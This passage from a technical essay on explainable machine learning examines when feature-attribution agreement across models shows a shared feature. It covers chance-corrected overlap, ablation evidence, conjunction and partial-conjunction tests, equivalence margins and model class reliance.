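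When two random lists each contain a tenth of the features, their average overlap is k/d, or about 0.1, however many features there are, but large overlaps are rarer with more features. In the waveform data, the top tenth contains two of the 21 features, and random lists have an overlap of at least 0.5 about 19 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the top tenth contains 307 of 3,072 values, and the standard deviation of the overlap is only 0.016, so random lists would practically never reach 0.2. This contradicts Apicella and colleagues, who suggested that accidental agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 than on tabular data.

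All these figures assume that every feature is equally likely to make the list. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, prove that for a given number of lists of a given length, the average number of features two lists share depends only on how often each feature is selected. If two lists are independent and feature f is on each with probability p_f, the expected number they share is the sum of p_f². This sum is smallest when the probabilities are equal. If both programs pick their 10 features at random from the same 25, each of the 25 has probability 0.4, and the lists share 25 · 0.16 = 4 features on average instead of 1.

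Kuncheva's consistency index corrects for chance:

index = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d),

where r is the number in common. Identical lists get 1 and random lists average 0. The correction matters most for long lists. Two lists of 50 out of 100 features with 30 in common have an overlap of 0.6, but an index of only 0.2. The index still assumes equal probabilities, so the random lists drawn from the same 25 features would average 0.33.

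A random control can change conclusions about whether scores agree. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compared the tokens that different scoring methods selected. Under one cutoff, integrated gradients and gradient times input selected about seven tokens per text and agreed with other methods no better than a pseudo-random selection did. Under another cutoff, which ignored negative scores and selected fewer tokens, every method agreed with the others better than the random selection did.

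### Agreement that comes from the input, the data or the method

Relevance maps for images often follow the image, for example because black pixels score 0 when the reference is black. Suppose 200 of an image's 1,000 pixels are bright, and the top 100 pixels of two unrelated networks are random halves of the bright ones. The two lists then share 50 pixels on average, an overlap of 0.5, although the overlap expected for random lists drawn from all the pixels, k/d, is only 0.1. A network with random weights is a better control than k/d because its maps follow the image too. If two trained networks' maps overlap no more with each other than with a random network's map, the overlap isn't evidence that the trained networks share a feature.

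Correlated data can have the same effect. Models A and B have the same conditional Shapley values, so someone comparing the scores would conclude that they share x2, which A never uses. Similar conditional scores show that the models make similar predictions and that x2 is correlated with whatever they use, both of which anyone can check without computing a score.

A scoring method can also make the same mistake on every model. Calm water looks dark in radar images, so a method that uses a black reference could give water low scores for several flood detectors that all depend on it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies the choice of replacement values for flood detection, warns that "high agreement can still be jointly wrong".

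Using a second scoring method helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on a German dataset of credit applicants. It treats agreement among them as evidence that a result isn't an artifact of one technique, though not that the result is correct or causal. This is reasonable, but the three methods are closely related, since two are versions of SHAP and KernelSHAP is based on LIME's regression. Agreement between less similar methods, such as LIME and a gradient method, would be stronger evidence.

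*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) adds that a robust method should give similar explanations for similar models and distinct explanations for distinct models. If a method gave every model the same map, every pair of models would appear to share features. Grad-CAM gave distinct explanations for Yang and Kim's object and scene networks, but guided backpropagation didn't, so agreement between two Grad-CAM maps is better evidence of a shared feature than agreement between two guided backpropagation maps.

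### Differences that come from the comparison

Scores can also differ even when the models use a feature in the same way. Classifiers with logits 3·x1 and 6·x1 assign every record to the same class, but when x1 equals 2, it scores 6 in the first and 12 in the second. With a cutoff of 10, only the second would appear to use x1.

The usual remedy is to rescale the scores within each model, as *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) does for three models before ranking their features. Rescaling removes the arbitrary unit but also the size of the effect. In a model with logit 0.01·x1, x1 gets 100 percent of the relevance although it hardly changes the output. If we add 9·x3 to model A's logit, x1's share at x1 = x3 = 2 falls from 100 to 25 percent, although changing x1 has the same effect on the logit as before.

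The same model can get different scores under different settings, as model A does when integrated gradients starts from two different references. Mixed settings can also hide a real difference between models. If one team computes conditional Shapley values for A and another computes marginal ones for B, both get (3, 3). Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share a value function, reference, path and distribution of replacement values. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. Although their rule is about comparing methods on a single model, it applies equally when one method is used to compare models.

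Sampling error can also produce spurious differences between models' scores. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran KernelSHAP ten times on each of 100 networks trained on breast tumour data. The average distance between two explanations of the same network was over 80,000 with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, and 0.2 with 125 samples. Some models needed up to 12 times as many samples as others for stable scores, so a number of samples that is adequate for one model may be too small for another. Scoring one model twice before comparing it with another would expose the problem.

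A top-k list treats the feature just above the cutoff as important and the one just below it as unimportant, even if their scores are nearly equal. Müller and colleagues point out that it is hard to say where importance stops when the scores decline evenly. In the first row below, the two models have almost the same scores, but their top-2 lists share only one feature. Sign agreement, a measure from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), is the fraction of the top k features that appear on both lists with the same sign.

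| Scores in model 1 | Scores in model 2 | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3.1, 3) | (5, 3, 3.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| (9, 1, 0) | (1, 9, 0) | 1 | 1 | 11.3 |
| (5, 3, 0) | (−5, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

In the last row, the top-2 lists match perfectly, although the first feature counts for the class in one model and against it in the other. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns of the case in the first row, where the distance is small even though the top features differ. Müller and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their starting weights and found that overlap and distance gave very different results in nearly all cases. Which measure showed the larger differences depended on the dataset and the scoring method.

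Collinear features cause a more common kind of difference. Model A and its mirror image give the two thermometers scores of (6, 0) and (0, 6), so their top-1 lists don't overlap, but the pair together scores 6 in both models. In the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found that "mean radius" and "mean perimeter", with a correlation of 0.99, swapped places in 28 percent of comparisons between retrained models. "Mean concavity" and "mean concave points", with a correlation of 0.96, did so in 42 percent. As with the thermometers, whether such a swap is a real difference depends on whether the ablation changes one feature or both together.

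One solution is to score similar features as a group. Another is to give partial credit when two lists contain similar rather than identical features, as the measures in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) do. In the paper's comparison on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, the adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one. Partial credit also raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose 100 features form five groups of 20. A random list of 10 features contains at least one member of any given group about 90 percent of the time, so two random lists will both include members from about four of the five groups. An analyst who compares groups therefore has to calculate the chance level for groups.

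### Overlap and ablation in two models of the heart

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) compared an overlap score with an ablation on the same two models, a transformer called VideoMAE and a convolutional network called R(2+1)D. Both models take ultrasound videos of the heart and estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They are regression models, so they output a quantity instead of a classifier's logit, but the reasoning is the same.

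The overlap score is the fraction of a map's highest-scored region that lies inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle. Han and Kim found the chance level by scoring random maps the same way. It was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the image. For the ablation, they replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image and recorded how much the estimate changed, then repeated this with a control region of equal area. They avoided black patches because a black area in an ultrasound image carries information of its own.

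| | VideoMAE, adults | R(2+1)D, adults | R(2+1)D, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the map's own region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against treating overlap as a sign that a model uses the ventricle. In 62 percent of the adult cases, removing the ventricle or the other areas that VideoMAE's map highlighted didn't change the model's estimate. Yet in those cases the map still pointed at the ventricle 3.39 times as often as chance, nearly the same as across all cases. Han and Kim also tested whether overlap could identify the cases in which a model depended on the ventricle. When one case with this dependence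 and one without it are drawn at random, the case with it has the higher overlap 52 percent of the time for VideoMAE and 67 percent for R(2+1)D, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The comparison between the two models is weaker because Han and Kim scored VideoMAE with a method that combines attention weights and gradients, but scored R(2+1)D with Grad-CAM. The 18 percent gap between 3.55 and 4.20 could come from the models, the scoring methods or both. Müller and colleagues left comparisons where both the model and the method differ out of their study. The ablation doesn't have this problem because it was the same for both models.

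Han and Kim emphasise that the models differ by 18 percent in overlap but by a factor of three in the ablation. This is partly because overlap can't exceed 1, which is 6.1 times chance, so no model could have scored three times as high as VideoMAE. VideoMAE's output runs from 0 to 1 and R(2+1)D's from 0 to 100. Dividing each model's ventricle effect by its control effect cancels the units, but it also makes the result depend on how much replacing the control region changes each model's output. Suppose replacing the ventricle moves both models' estimates by 6 percentage points, while replacing the control region moves one by 1 point and the other by 3. The ratios are 6 and 2, although both models depend on the ventricle equally. The factor of three therefore doesn't support Han and Kim's claim that the models differ threefold in how much of the prediction the ventricle accounts for. Multiplying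 VideoMAE's changes by 100 would allow a direct comparison.

The chance correction also affects how the settings rank. Han and Kim claim that overlap ranks the three settings correctly, but in their results R(2+1)D has a higher overlap for children than for adults, even though the ablation effect is smaller for children. Multiplying by the chance level recovers the raw overlaps, which are 0.69 for adults and 0.58 for children. Kuncheva's kind of correction, which subtracts the chance level and divides by 1 minus the chance level, gives 0.63 and 0.53. This ranks adults first, as the ablation does.

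The paper describes 3.55 as an average over three versions of VideoMAE trained with different seeds, but this doesn't match the overlaps it reports for them. Those were 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505, which average 0.497, or 3.0 times the chance level of 0.164. With 3.0 in place of 3.55, the gap between the two models would be about 39 percent.

To test whether a model uses a feature, the ablation also has to remove that feature everywhere it appears. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the effect on VideoMAE was 2.0 times control. When they replaced it in only the two frames that the expert had traced, the ratio was 0.95. The lower ratio doesn't show that the model ignores the ventricle, because the ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames.

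With that ablation, both models' estimates respond more to the loss of the ventricle than to that of a control region, so on average they share this feature. This doesn't carry over to individual patients, because VideoMAE's estimate usually didn't respond. And a model that gets the same information from the muscle around the ventricle would appear not to use the ventricle.

### Rankings that agree across many models

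Other studies infer robustness from agreement alone. Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, trained 21 models on 96 experiments in electrospinning, which uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. The models predict the fibres' diameter from the solution's concentration, the voltage, the flow rate and the distance to the collector. The paper calls concentration "fully robust" because it had the highest mean absolute SHAP value in all 21 models, and calls flow rate and voltage model-dependent because their ranks varied.

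All 21 models rank the same feature first, and this is not a coincidence. If each model's top feature were chosen at random, the chance of all 21 matching would be less than one in a trillion. The models aren't independent, since they were trained on the same 96 experiments and four are versions of linear regression, but they include decision trees, neural networks and other quite different designs.

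Below first place, the models' rankings agree no more than chance would produce. The paper reports an average top-3 overlap of 0.778 and an average rank correlation of 0.584, which it describes as moderate agreement. With only four features, random top-3 lists have an average overlap of 0.75. If all models ranked concentration first and the other three features at random, the expected values would be 0.778 and 0.6, so the moderate agreement comes from that one feature.

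A feature's rank can vary even when every model uses it. Suppose the scores for concentration, flow rate, distance and voltage are 40, 21, 20 and 19 in one model and 40, 19, 20 and 21 in another. Flow rate drops from second place to last, although both models depend on it almost equally. Ranks also depend on the range of each setting in the experiments. Concentration varied from 8 to 12 percent and flow rate from 0.2 to 0.4 millilitres per hour. A wider range of flow rates could have raised the score for flow rate in every model.

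Agreement between rankings supports a conclusion about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the explanations of equally accurate models with the known process that generated their data. Explanations tended to be closer to that process when the models' feature rankings agreed more, and agreement between rankings was more informative about this than agreement between predictions. This makes it more plausible that concentration is the best predictor of fibre diameter in these experiments. However, the result is a correlation, so it doesn't give a level of agreement at which a ranking becomes reliable. It also concerns what the data contain, not whether each model uses a feature.

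Combining rankings can hide disagreement between models. The lipid nanoparticle study takes the median of each feature's ranks in three models, so a feature ranked 1, 2 and 40 gets a consensus rank of 2. A reader who sees only the consensus won't know that one model may hardly use the feature.

Two models' complete rankings can also correlate strongly when their top features differ. Suppose the same 50 of 100 features rank in the top half for both models, but the order within each half is random. The expected rank correlation is 0.75, yet the top-10 lists share only two features on average. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) found a similar pattern in six models that use 47 features to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air. The rank correlations between models were 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because most features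 barely mattered in any of the models. The paper compared the top-5 lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The index averaged 0.44, about the value for three shared features. It was 0.11 for the worst pair, which shared one feature. Two random lists would share at least one feature 45 percent of the time.

Balfaqih and Arief then replaced each model's top five SHAP features with their average values. This moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. They conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models. The test shows that each model depends on its own top features, but it doesn't rule out that it also depends on another model's. To check, they could give the logistic regression average values for the random forest's top five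 features and measure how far its predictions move.

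## What would establish that a feature is shared?

Suppose they run that check and the logistic regression's predictions move by 2 percentage points. That change is hard to interpret on its own. A trained model is a fixed function, so a single changed output proves that it depends on the feature. But training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so nearly every network depends at least slightly on nearly every input.

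A useful claim has to be more specific, for example that replacing the feature changes the output by more than a stated amount, or by more than replacing an unrelated feature does. Researchers can measure the change only on a sample of inputs, so they need a significance test. With several models, they also have to decide how many the claim covers.

### Tests for one model

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. It computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. The common tests of feature relevance have different null hypotheses, and most of these hypotheses concern the data rather than a particular model.

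A permutation test of a fitted model computes permutation importance on new records to test the null hypothesis that shuffling the feature does not raise this model's expected loss. Rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that the feature is related to the label, as the model x1 − x2 in the first section illustrates. Ordinary training can produce such models. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model learned the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2 from two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the label.

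Another permutation test, called PIMP, retrains the model many times on shuffled labels and checks whether the feature's original importance is higher than its importance in the retrained models. The null hypothesis is that the feature and the label are unrelated in the data.

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) calls a feature null if the label is independent of it once all the other features are known. The paper's conditional randomisation test is a test of whether a feature is null.

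1. Compute any importance statistic for the feature.
2. Replace the feature's values with random draws from its distribution given the other features, without looking at the labels.
3. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the last two steps many times.

If 9 of 999 redrawn versions score at least as high as the original, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

The statistic can be the accuracy of one fitted model on new records. A small p-value is then evidence that the feature adds information about the label and that the model uses it. A model that ignores the feature has the same accuracy after every redraw, so its p-value is 1. A large p-value is not evidence for either conclusion. For the two thermometers, every redraw returns the original reading, so the p-value for x1 is 1 even in model A.

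Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which three features are related by an exact equation and all count as null. With any noise in the equation, the definition no longer has this problem. In practice, though, telling two nearly identical features apart takes a great deal of data.

Knockoffs test the same null hypothesis for all features at once. A program generates an artificial copy of every feature without using the labels, so that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged. It trains a new model on the originals and the copies, then subtracts each copy's score from its original's. For a null feature, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. So if 40 features have a difference of 2 or more and 4 have a difference of −2 or less, about 4 of the 40 are probably false discoveries. The method can keep the expected share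 of false discoveries below a chosen level, but this guarantee requires the distribution of the features to be known.

LOCO can also serve as a test, and *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed it for that purpose. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) states the null hypothesis that leaving out the feature does not change predictive performance, and tests it with a normal approximation. This hypothesis is true for each of two thermometers that always agree, and *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the same warning about any two perfectly correlated variables. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that the method extends to several variables, so an analyst can leave out both at once.

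| Test | Null hypothesis | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the feature in a fitted model | This model's expected loss does not rise | The model |
| Shuffle the labels and retrain | The feature and the label are unrelated | The data |
| Conditional randomisation | The feature adds nothing once the others are known | The data |
| Knockoffs | The same, for every feature | The data |
| Leave out the feature and retrain | A model without the feature predicts as well | The data and the training method |

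A shared feature is one that several existing models depend on, so the evidence has to come from altering those models' inputs. Since the definition refers to the output and not the loss, the test should measure changes in the output.

### From one model to several

Suppose ablating the same feature in the same way in three models gives p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.30. Whether this is strong evidence depends on the claim.

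| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model depends on the feature | Fisher's method, if the tests are independent | 0.00007 |
| At least one model depends on the feature | 3 × the smallest p-value | 0.003 |
| At least two models depend on the feature | 2 × the second smallest p-value | 0.004 |
| All three models depend on the feature | The largest p-value | 0.30 |

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values, which gives 0.0000006, and calculates the probability that three independent tests would give a product that small if no model depended on the feature. Two strong results are enough to make that probability tiny, whatever the third result is.

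The null hypothesis for the claim that all three models depend on the feature is that at least one of them does not. If the third model does not, its p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5 percent of the time, so all three p-values fall below 0.05 at most 5 percent of the time. The largest p-value can therefore be used without correction. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* calls this an intersection–union test.

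The claim about at least two models requires a partial conjunction test, which Benjamini and Heller introduced in 2008. For a claim about at least u of n models, the null hypothesis is that at least n − u + 1 of them do not depend on the feature (*A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, 2025). Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, describe Benjamini and Heller's procedure, which ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest with any valid method. With u = 2, the null hypothesis can be true even if one model depends on the feature, and that model's p-value could be arbitrarily small. Ignoring the smallest p-value, 0.001, prevents one such model from causing a rejection by itself. The Bonferroni method then multiplies the smaller of the two remaining p-values by 2, which gives 0.004.

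Testing u = 1, 2 and 3 in order, and stopping at the first failure, gives a lower bound on how many models depend on the feature. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) uses this bound to count the studies that support a finding. Here the p-values are 0.003, 0.004 and 0.30, so the bound is two. A partial conjunction test generally doesn't identify which models depend on the feature. Holm's method can identify them because it tests each model separately, with a correction for the number of models. In this example it gives the same three p-values and links the first two to particular models.

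Machine-learning researchers already use partial conjunction tests to compare algorithms. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses them to estimate the number of datasets on which one algorithm beats another. The same calculation works with models in place of datasets.

### What an average can hide

Researchers often average a feature's scores over models and test whether the average is above zero. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, show a problem with this kind of test when the true score can't be negative. They studied programs that use brain scans to predict what task a person was doing. The true accuracy of such a program can't be below chance, so the average over people is above chance if accuracy is above chance for even one person. A significant average therefore shows only that the effect exists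 in some people.

The mean squared change in a logit has the same property. If one of ten models is model A and the other nine ignore x1, shuffling x1 gives one score of 18 and nine scores of 0. The average is 1.8, which is positive even though 90 percent of the models don't use the feature. Allefeld and colleagues also found in simulations that the test on accuracies was more likely to be significant when the underlying effects varied more between people, whereas evidence that an effect is typical should get weaker as the effects vary more.

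Signed scores have the opposite problem, because they can cancel across models as well as across inputs. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) simulated an experiment with a true average effect of zero and large differences between people. When tested individually, 32 of the 50 participants had a significant effect, though about 2.5 would be expected by chance. The average effect was, correctly, not significant. If a claim about several models includes the direction of the effect, each model needs a one-sided test in that direction.

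### Conjunction tests in brain imaging

Brain researchers had to distinguish "at least one" from "every" when they looked for areas active in both task A and task B. In 1999, Friston and colleagues proposed a test based on the weakest of several results. It computes the probability that all of them would be at least that strong if there were no effect anywhere. With three independent tests, this probability is the cube of the largest p-value. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.30, it is 0.3³ = 0.027, which is significant.

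*Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics*, a comparison of patients and controls at three psychiatric centres, states the resulting rule. A connection counts as common to all three datasets if every p-value is below 0.368, the cube root of 0.05. The paper reports its own findings at stricter thresholds, but the rule as stated allows three results to count as a common finding even if each would be dismissed on its own.

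Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) surveyed uses of the 1999 test in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* and found that researchers very often took a significant result to mean that every effect was present. The test's null hypothesis is that no effect is present, so rejecting it shows only that at least one is. Nichols and colleagues recommend using the largest p-value instead, which requires every comparison to be significant on its own. Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) reply in *Conjunction revisited*. They accept that rejecting the usual null hypothesis shows only that one or more effects are present, and they reformulate conjunction as a claim that k or more are present.

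Requiring detection in every model increases the chance of missing a feature that is shared. If each of three independent tests has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all three detect it 51 percent of the time. With ten models, this falls to 11 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of confirming a feature in all ten, each test needs a power of about 99 percent, which requires many more test inputs.

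### Common test inputs and many features

Researchers normally run all their models on the same test inputs, so differences between the models can't come from the inputs. But this means the models' p-values are not independent. If the sample happens to contain many inputs on which the feature has a large effect, the p-values will all be too small.

As an extreme case, suppose the three "models" are copies of one model with a p-value of 0.05. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.006, although the copies add no evidence. The largest p-value is still 0.05, and the Bonferroni value, three times the smallest, is 0.15. The largest-p-value test and the Bonferroni versions above are valid under any dependence between the tests, so they are safer for models that share test inputs.

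Testing many features produces false positives. If 100 features have no effect in a model, about five will have p-values below 0.05, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99 percent. Requiring significance in three models doesn't necessarily help, because a feature that matters in only two of them still has a 5 percent chance of reaching significance in the third.

One remedy is to compute the largest p-value for each feature and correct these values for the number of features. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* does this for points in the brain, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For 100 features, this method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k · 0.05/100, and accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. The expected share of false discoveries is then at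 most 5 percent if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain ways.

Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues warn in *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses* that this correction can be extremely conservative. If none of three models uses a feature, the probability that three independent p-values all fall below 0.05 is 0.000125, far below the 5 percent that the correction allows for. They recommend discarding the features with large p-values, then correcting only within the rest, with an adjustment for the selection. A simpler solution is to choose ten candidate features on one set of inputs and test them on another, so that the correction has to cover only those ten.

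### When a test finds no effect

The third model's p-value of 0.30 could result from too few test inputs, so it doesn't show that the model doesn't use the feature. Showing that the feature's effect is negligible requires an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect the analyst would treat as negligible.

Suppose we measure effects in standard deviations of a model's logit and set the margin at 0.1. For a model whose logit has a standard deviation of 3, this is a change of 0.3, enough to move a probability from 50 to 57 percent. In the third model, replacing the feature has an effect 0.052 larger than replacing a control feature, with a standard error of 0.1. The one-sided p-value is 0.30. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.22, which includes both zero and effects twice the margin, so we can't tell from these data whether the third model shares the feature.

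With 25 times as many inputs, the standard error falls to 0.02. If the estimate stays at 0.052, the p-value is 0.005 and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.09. The effect is now clearly above zero and below the margin. Someone who looked only at the p-value would call the feature shared by all three models, although its effect in the third is too small to matter.

It is better to use the same margin, here 0.1, to conclude that a model depends on a feature and to conclude that it doesn't. The model depends on the feature if the whole interval lies above 0.1, and doesn't depend on it to any relevant extent if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Otherwise the result is undecided. A feature is shared only if the whole interval lies above 0.1 in every model. The analyst must set the margin before seeing the results and should base it on how the models will be used, such as the smallest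 change in probability that would alter a patient's treatment.

### Named models and training procedures

A hospital that runs three particular models wants to know about those three, while a researcher who trains ten networks usually wants to draw conclusions about networks trained the same way. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* points out that methods for estimating how common an effect is among people can be applied directly to deep neural networks.

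If ten out of ten independent training runs produce a model that depends on the feature, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the fraction of all runs that would do so is about 74 percent. If that fraction is γ, the chance of ten out of ten is γ¹⁰, which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.74. If only nine of the ten models depend on the feature, the bound falls to 61 percent. A bound of 90 percent requires 29 out of 29, and 99 percent requires 299 out of 299. No number of runs can show that every run would produce a model that depends on the feature.

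The calculation assumes that each test is always right. If α is the false positive rate, a run gives a positive result with probability γ + (1 − γ)·α, as Ince and colleagues note. With α = 0.05, ten positive results give a lower bound of 73 percent for γ. Because a test may also miss small effects, γ is the proportion of models in which this test, with this number of inputs, would correctly detect the feature.

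Allefeld and colleagues derive a similar bound from the largest p-value. If at most a fraction γ of N independent runs would use the feature, the chance that every p-value is at or below p is at most

((1 − γ)·p + γ)ᴺ.

For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.30, setting this to 0.05 gives γ = 0.10. These results therefore support only the claim that more than about 10 percent of runs use the feature, although the 1999 test would have declared a common finding. Three perfect results would raise the bound to only 37 percent, even though they would establish that all three named models use the feature.

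All of this requires independent runs. Ten classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model, like the 200 of Loncour and colleagues, can support a claim about fine-tuning that model. They count as a single run for a claim that also covers repeating the pretraining, and one success in one run gives a lower bound of 5 percent. Two classifiers from each of five separately pretrained models would count as five runs, and five successes would give a lower bound of 55 percent.

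If all ten networks learn from the same records, the bound applies only to networks trained on those records. Drawing new training sets from one pool helps, but the sets overlap, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Ewald and colleagues describe corrected intervals.

### A design for several models

The following design tests whether a group of named models shares a feature.

1. Set aside inputs that none of the models trained on, and divide them in two.
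2. On the first half, compute relevance scores and choose a few candidate features. Put collinear features into groups, and fix the ablation, the controls and the margin.
3. On the second half, replace each candidate in every model, using the same replacement values for the same inputs.
4. Do the same with control groups that have as many features as the candidate and vary about as much.
5. Divide each effect by the standard deviation of that model's logit on unaltered inputs, subtract the control effect, and compute a confidence interval by resampling the inputs.
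6. Call the feature shared if the interval lies above the margin in every model, after correcting for the number of candidates.

Relevance scores only suggest candidates in this design, so a poor scoring method can miss a shared feature but can't create one.

Subtracting the control effect avoids the problem with the ratios in the study of heart videos, which depended partly on how strongly each model responded to the control. However, the model may use a control feature, and the difference then understates the candidate's effect. Using several random control groups and reporting both the candidate and control effects makes this visible.

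Scaling hides the absolute size of an effect, as it does with relevance scores, so the analyst should also report the unscaled changes in probability.

The thermometers show the effect of grouping. The table gives the root mean squared change in the logit after shuffling, divided by the logit's standard deviation, which is 3. A control feature that no model uses would score 0.

| Model | x1 alone | x2 alone | Both, shuffled together |
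|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3·x1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B: 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 13·x1 − 10·x2 | 6.13 | 4.71 | 1.41 |
| Mirror image of A: 3·x2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With a margin of 0.1, all four models share the pair of thermometers, but they don't share either thermometer on its own. If the mirror-image model is excluded, the other three also share x1. A pairwise Z-test on the scores of x1 and x2 can't establish any of this, because it compares the features' average scores and doesn't test whether each model depends on either feature.

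## What can be claimed about every accurate model?

The four models in that table are only a few of those that fit the thermometer data equally well. A claim such as "no accurate model can do without the temperature" also covers models that nobody has trained, so tests on a few specific models can't support it. We need a definition of "accurate" and a way to find which of all the models that meet it rely on the temperature least and most.

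### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues begin with a model class F, such as all linear models, and a reference model whose accuracy sets the standard. The reference might be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference:

R(ε) = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε}.

The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

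Model reliance, the ratio of a model's loss with the feature shuffled to its ordinary loss, describes one model. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set:

[MCR−, MCR+] = [lowest reliance in R(ε), highest reliance in R(ε)].

If MCR+ is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If MCR− is well above 1, every accurate model in the class relies substantially on the feature.

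In the thermometer example, the class contains all models with logit w1·x1 + w2·x2 and nonnegative weights, and a model counts as accurate if its weights sum to 3. The mean squared change in the logit from shuffling x1 is 2·w1², which ranges from 0 when w1 is 0 to 18 when w1 is 3. Shuffling x1 and x2 together always gives 18, so every accurate model depends on the temperature, but for each thermometer there is an accurate model that gives it zero weight.

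Training a few models can't show that MCR− is high. Every accurate model's reliance is at least MCR−, so the lowest value found among trained models is only an upper bound on it. Suppose we train the thermometer model by gradient descent from starting weights between −0.1 and 0.1. The final weights then lie between 1.4 and 1.6, and the effect of x1 lies between 3.9 and 5.1. The model 3·x2 is just as accurate and ignores x1, but even a thousand such runs wouldn't find it, and we might wrongly conclude that every accurate model needs x1. Showing that every accurate model needs a feature requires a search through the whole class, though a single accurate model that ignores the feature is enough to refute the claim.

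### Searching the whole class

Fisher and colleagues found a way to bound the reliance of infinitely many models with a single minimisation. Let L be a model's ordinary loss and S its loss after shuffling. Choose a number γ of at least 0, find the model in the class that minimises γ·L + S, and call the minimum h. Every model then satisfies γ·L + S ≥ h. Dividing by L gives S/L ≥ h/L − γ, and an accurate model has a loss of at most some limit Lmax, so

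reliance ≥ h/Lmax − γ.

Suppose the label is 3·x1 plus noise with variance 9. We measure squared error and accept models with a loss up to 25 percent above the best. The best loss is 9, so Lmax is 11.25. A model whose weights sum to s has a loss of 9 + (3 − s)², which becomes 18 + s² when we shuffle both thermometers together.

| γ | s at the minimum | h | Lower bound on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
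| 0 | 0 | 18 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 42 | 1.73 |

The model with s = 1.5 has a loss of exactly 11.25 and a reliance of 20.25/11.25 = 1.8, so the bound in the second row can't be improved. A binary search finds this γ by adjusting it until the minimising model's loss equals the limit.

For many model classes, each step in the search for MCR- is no harder than training a model on an enlarged, reweighted dataset. MCR+ is harder to compute, because the search may have to minimise a difference between two losses. Both values are easy to compute for linear regression with squared error, but Fisher and colleagues describe the problem as open for neural networks.

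The search uses losses from one sample. To reach a conclusion about the population, Fisher and colleagues widen the tolerance by

2B·√(ln(3/δ)/(2n)),

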